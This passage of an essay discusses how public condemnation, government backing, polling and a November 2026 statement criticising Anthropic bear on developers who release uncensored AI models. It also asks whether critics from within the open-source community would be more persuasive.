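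People can hold power and still feel like rebels, because they choose which establishment to measure themselves against. Someone who sees universities, newspapers and the leading AI companies as the establishment may feel brave attacking them even with the president on his side. In the experiments by Hahl and colleagues, the participants who admired a lying candidate responded to a grievance in a story they had just read. A lasting grievance could presumably survive an election victory.

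Official support should weaken both of the main effects of condemnation. If Washington and a large venture capital firm are ready to help, being denounced harms the target less, so it proves less to admirers and frightens bystanders less. Terman told CISAC that states resist a norm more readily when they have allies who feel the same way, and a start-up founder deciding whether to skip safety tests may reason similarly. Developers would probably become more indifferent to condemnation, which would look like defiance to a critic but would not mean that the condemnation had backfired.

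The government's support also has limits. Officials attacked people who want AI development slowed or regulated, but didn't praise anyone for removing a model's refusals. The same administration had considered banning Chinese open models, on which many uncensored models are built. Andy Ogles, the congressman who spoke of a "black market", is a Republican. A hobbyist who alters a Qwen model might therefore be out of favour with both AI safety researchers and the White House, and could more fairly claim to be a rebel than Marc Andreessen could.

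### What the public thinks

The public did not clearly side with the defiers before the backlash. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. Large majorities of both parties favored the rules. In April 2025, the Pew Research Center reported that 58% of adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

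These surveys are more than a year old and predate Coxon's warning. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that the importance Americans attach to AI rose more in one week of September 2026 than in the previous year. This polling measures attention, and the opinions of people who pay more attention to AI could move in either direction, particularly if Republicans hear from their president that the danger is a hoax.

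We also can't infer much from a poll on regulation about how people would judge one developer. Someone can want the government to test powerful models and have no objection to a neighbour running a small uncensored one for fiction. The numbers are some evidence that a company selling to the general public would be unwise to boast about skipping safety tests. But the views of 80% of Americans may not matter to a maker whose audience is a forum, and going against those views may even be part of the appeal.

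### A statement that both sides signed

On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", though Anthropic had done much of the warning about AI itself. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from AI safety researchers to accelerationists and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

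The statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to its decision in February to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally. This is a charge of hypocrisy, so people could sign it for opposite reasons. A safety researcher might think the warnings are right and that Anthropic should heed them, while an accelerationist might think the warnings were never sincere.

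Motives are mixed here as well. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI, an Anthropic competitor. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had more reason than usual to care about its reputation, and it was a good time for the critics to speak.

As of early December, it was too soon to know whether the statement would change what Anthropic did, but it has probably made Anthropic a weaker critic of other developers' releases. The next developer Anthropic condemns can reply by quoting a long list of respected names, some from the safety community. That developer could then seem to have the mainstream on its side, at least against Anthropic. It may be fair to condemn a lab for failing to live up to its own warnings, but doing so may also leave fewer people who will be believed when they warn about a dangerous model.

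### Would open-source developers make better critics?

The psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Armin Imani found in 2004 that people take criticism of their group better from a member than from an outsider. Outsiders with long experience of the group did no better than those without it. The best person to criticise a reckless open release might therefore be someone who has published good open models. On this evidence, an Anthropic engineer would still be treated as an outsider, however much they knew about open models.

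Hugging Face's treatment of GPT-4chan is the closest thing to a test. Few people could accuse Clem Delangue, its chief executive, of wanting to abolish open models, yet some users still resented the block. Hugging Face also had the power to remove the file, so its success in limiting downloads is weak evidence that Kilcher's admirers found Delangue more persuasive than the professors who signed the letter.

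Insiders have much the same reasons to keep quiet as allied governments do. A developer who criticises a popular maker may lose collaborators and followers, and may fear that politicians will quote the criticism to support a ban. Those who do speak are likely to make narrow complaints, such as about a missing test or a breached licence, and to avoid the question of whether uncensored models should exist, partly because many of them think such models should.

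Critics outside the community could still go through its members, as governments sometimes do. Conley Tyler describes South Africa agreeing to sponsor a UN resolution aimed at another African country, on the assumption that its sponsorship would have more effect than a European country's. An AI company that finds a dangerous flaw in an open model could send the evidence to an independent open-source developer and let them decide whether to publish it. The developer would have to be free to disagree. If the forum's members learned that the company had paid for the criticism or approved the wording, they would treat the developer as the company's spokesman and probably trust both less the next time.
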